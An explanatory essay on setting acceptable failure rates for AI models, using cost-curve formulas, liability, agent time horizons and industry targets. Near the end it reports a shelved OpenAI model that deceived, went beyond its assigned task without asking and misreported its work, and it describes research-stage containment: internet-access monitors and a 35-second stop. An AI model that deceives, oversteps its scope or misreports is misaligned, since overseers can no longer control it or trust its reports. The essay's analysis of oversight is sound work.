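Suppose a model will answer V queries over its lifetime, and each failure does H dollars of harm on average. If the developer spends C on safety and reaches a failure rate of r(C), the total cost to everyone is

C + V·H·r(C)

This total is lowest when one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

On an exponential curve, r = A·exp(−kC), one more dollar lowers the failure rate by k·r, which prevents k·r·V·H dollars of harm. Setting this equal to 1 gives the best failure rate:

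r = 1/(k·V·H)

If use grows tenfold, the best failure rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the expected number of failures, 1/(k·H), stays the same. Suppose each factor of ten costs $10 million and each failure does $100 of harm. The developer should then stop reducing the failure rate when the expected number of failures is about 43,000, which would do $4.3 million of harm. That is a failure rate of 0.0043% if the model answers a billion queries, and 0.000043% if it answers 100 billion.

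On a power-law curve, r = a·C^(−b), one more dollar lowers the failure rate by b·r/C. The best spending is then

C = (a·b·V·H)^(1/(1+b))

and the best failure rate is proportional to (V·H)^(−b/(1+b)). With b = 0.5, it falls only as the cube root of use, so total failures grow as V^(2/3). The table shows what should happen when use grows a thousandfold:

| Cost curve | Best failure rate | Total failures | Spending on safety |
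|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1/1,000 of the old rate | Unchanged | Three more nines at the usual price |
| Power law, b = 1 | 1/32 | 32 times as many | 32 times as much |
| Power law, b = 0.5 | 1/10 | 100 times as many | 100 times as much |

Cutting the failure rate by another factor of ten is justified only if use grows tenfold on the exponential curve, 100-fold on the power law with b = 1, and 1,000-fold with b = 0.5.

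Adding a floor, f, to the power law doesn't change the best amount to spend, because each extra dollar still lowers the failure rate as much as it would without the floor. But over V queries, the floor adds V·f failures that the method can't prevent. A floor of 0.01% adds 10 million failures over 100 billion queries.

### Costs that grow with use

These formulas apply when the developer pays for safety once. If a safeguard instead costs c dollars per query, the total becomes V·(c + H·r(c)), and the best failure rate no longer depends on V. Suppose longer reasoning costs 0.1 cents per query for each tenfold cut in the failure rate, and each failure does $100 of harm. The best failure rate is then about 1 in 230,000 at any volume, so the number of failures grows in proportion to use.

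In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was expanding the monitoring of its models' reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If an ordinary query cost 1 cent, the monitoring would add 0.2 cents. If each failure did $100 of harm, it would pay for itself by preventing at least one failure in every 50,000 queries.

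### When the floor is too high

A model does more good than harm only if the value of an average query exceeds r·H. Suppose a query is worth 20 cents to the user, and a failure does $10,000 of harm. The failure rate then has to be below 1 in 50,000. If the method has a floor of 1 in 10,000, each query does $1 of expected harm, and the developer has three ways to reduce it:

- Restrict use. If 5% of the queries, say those about drug doses, cause 90% of the failures, refusing them cuts the expected harm to about 11 cents per remaining query. If failures are spread evenly, refusing some queries lowers the total number of failures but leaves the harm per query at $1.
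- Add an independent safeguard. A checker that catches 90% of failures cuts the expected harm to 10 cents, provided that it doesn't miss the same cases that the model gets wrong.
- Limit the harm. If the model can't pay out more than $1,000 without a person's approval, and that caps the harm of a failure at $1,000, the expected harm is again 10 cents.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a coding assistant can be useful despite frequent mistakes because a programmer reads its work before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a good assistant, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system.

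### Objections to the calculation

Catastrophic harm has no agreed price. Suppose a catastrophe does $1 billion of harm and, on an exponential curve, each factor of ten also costs $1 billion. The stopping point given by the formula is then an expected 0.43 catastrophes over the model's lifetime, or about a one in three chance of at least one. Many people would reject that trade even if they accepted both prices. Treating the harm as infinite doesn't help, because the formula then gives a target failure rate of zero, which no amount of spending reaches on any of the curves.

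A regulator could instead set the acceptable chance of a catastrophe and let the developer find the cheapest way to meet it. Limiting that chance to 1 in 1,000 over 100 billion queries would require a failure rate of 1 in 100 trillion, far lower than direct testing could show. For jailbreaks, where a single success may be enough to cause a catastrophe, the target could be a minimum cost to the attacker.

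Another objection is that the company paying for safety often doesn't suffer the harm. Suppose a company bears only 1% of the harm, through lost customers, refunds and lawsuits. If it minimises its own costs, it will use H/100 in place of H. On an exponential curve, it will accept 100 times as many failures as would be best for everyone. On a power law with b = 0.5, it will accept only 4.6 times as many, because further cuts are so expensive that even a company bearing all the harm would stop early. Making companies liable for harm therefore prevents the largest share of failures when further cuts are cheap.

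The developer also rarely knows which curve applies, and the curve's shape determines whether it is worse to aim too low or too high. The table gives the loss from choosing a failure rate ten times too low or too high, compared with choosing the best one. Each nine costs $10 million on the exponential curve, and the best spending is $10 million on the power laws.

| Cost curve | Target ten times too strict | Target ten times too lax |
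|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $6 million | $29 million |
| Power law, b = 1 | $81 million | $81 million |
| Power law, b = 0.5 | $972 million | $170 million |

If a developer is unsure how much harm failures will cause but knows that each tenfold reduction in the failure rate will cost the same, it should lean towards the stricter target. If the cost rises steeply with each reduction, the money wasted on an overly strict target can exceed the cost of the harm from an overly lax one. The developer can put off choosing a target by paying for one reduction at a time and checking what it cost, as long as early users can tolerate the higher failure rate.

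### Long tasks

A failure rate per query is less informative for an agent that works on one task for hours, because one mistake can ruin all the work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the task's length, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of all two-day tasks.

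If T(p) is the length at which an agent succeeds with probability p, the model gives

T(p)/T(q) = ln(p)/ln(q)

If an agent completes tasks of a given length half the time, it will therefore complete tasks about a third as long 80% of the time, and tasks 1/69 as long 99% of the time. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate requires tasks about one-tenth as long.

To raise an agent's success rate on long tasks of a given length from 50% to 99%, a developer has to cut its failure rate per minute 69-fold, or by 1.8 factors of ten. If the failure rate falls exponentially with spending, this costs 1.8 times as much as a single tenfold cut. If it follows a power law with exponent b, total spending has to rise 69-fold when b = 1 and about 4,800-fold when b = 0.5.

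The non-profit METR measures these lengths, which it calls time horizons, mainly on software tasks. Its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 50% horizons were 4 to 6 times as long as 80% horizons, while Ord's model predicts a ratio of 3.1. The ratio has been higher for some later models. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 14. METR corrected a mistake in its method the following month, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If that model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, the ratio was at least 5.

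Part of the gap may come from the curve METR fits. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.6, the 14-fold difference between its two horizons would shrink to 4.5-fold, close to Ord's prediction.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If Astra succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks, and its chance of failure is constant throughout a task, it reaches 99% success only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. At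 the reported rate of progress, the task length for any given success rate grows tenfold in about a year, so under Ord's model the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length falls by a factor of ten about every year.

### How uncertain the 99% horizon is

Ord has since abandoned the constant chance of failure. A reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) used a Weibull curve, which allows the chance of failing in the next minute to rise or fall as the task goes on:

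S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here S is the chance of success on a task of length t, and s sets the timescale. The chance of failing per minute is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. (This k is unrelated to the k of the exponential cost curve.) Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6. With that value, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% only on two-minute tasks.

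METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton adds that even the best systems make some random errors on easy tasks. If an agent fails 2% of the time on even the shortest tasks, it has no 99% horizon, which is the same problem as a floor in a cost curve.

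The average over all tasks can also hide large differences between them. Suppose an agent fails about once per 1,000 hours of work on half of its tasks, and about once per hour on the other half. Overall, it reaches 99% success only on tasks of about a minute, but on the easier half it reaches 99% on tasks of up to ten hours. A company that can identify the easier tasks in advance can therefore give the agent much longer tasks of that kind than the average suggests.

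Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a mixture can explain a falling failure rate. If the 80% horizon on a curve like METR's is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could come from tasks that each have a constant chance of failure per minute, with that chance differing between tasks. The curve therefore can't show whether agents become more reliable as they work. METR's data do show large differences between tasks. On those that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. But METR runs each task only about six times, so a perfect record on one task is far too little evidence of 99% reliability.

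Tests on short tasks may also overestimate a model's accuracy on the steps of longer ones. In each of four experiments with two open models, Zhao found that accuracy on the same first steps was lower when the task had twice its normal number of steps. A large part of the drop came from the longer lists that the models had to work with. A developer who needs 99% success on long tasks should therefore test whole tasks as well as their parts.

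### Targets in other industries

The aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours is a rate, so the expected number of accidents grows with the amount of flying. A target of one failure per billion queries would allow 12 failures a week at the volume assumed for OpenAI. Rabanser and colleagues cite the SIL 4 standard for industrial safety equipment, which they say requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. That limit isn't a rate per hour, so it can't be compared directly with the aviation target.

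Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations set minimum consistency and safety scores for moving an AI agent from a trial to real work, with stricter requirements for agents that work without supervision. Consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the others scores 1. Both fail equally often, but a company could make the second agent safe by not giving it the tasks it fails.

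Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had risen much more. Recent models were better than earlier ones at recognising their own failures in simulated customer service, but not on a more open-ended set of research tasks, so restricting use would be harder there. These tests are much too small to show that an agent meets an aviation-style target. The larger one had 165 tasks with five runs each, so even if an agent succeeded in all 825 runs, its failure rate could be as high as 0.4%.

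### The limits that AI developers publish

OpenAI publishes many measured failure rates, but a measurement doesn't commit the company to a maximum. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it manages severe risks under laws such as the EU's AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This threshold concerns severity, and a deployment target would also need a limit on the probability of such an event.

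In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without asking. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it was also more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI therefore gave up some usefulness by holding it back.

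If the bar was the predecessor's performance, it was a relative target. A relative target is practical because the developer can run the same tests on both models, and doesn't need to put a price on harm or predict how many people will use the model. But if each model is only as safe as the last while use doubles, the number of failures doubles too. On an exponential cost curve, doubling use halves the best failure rate.

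On the day of that decision, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a leading model. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

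OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When its staff start using a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. This order limits use and potential harm while the failure rate is least certain.

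At the research stage, OpenAI sets a numerical limit on response time rather than failure rate. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if a monitor detects a model reaching the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. An agent that takes two actions per second could take 70 more in that time, so the protection depends on what those actions can do and how quickly somebody notices the failure.
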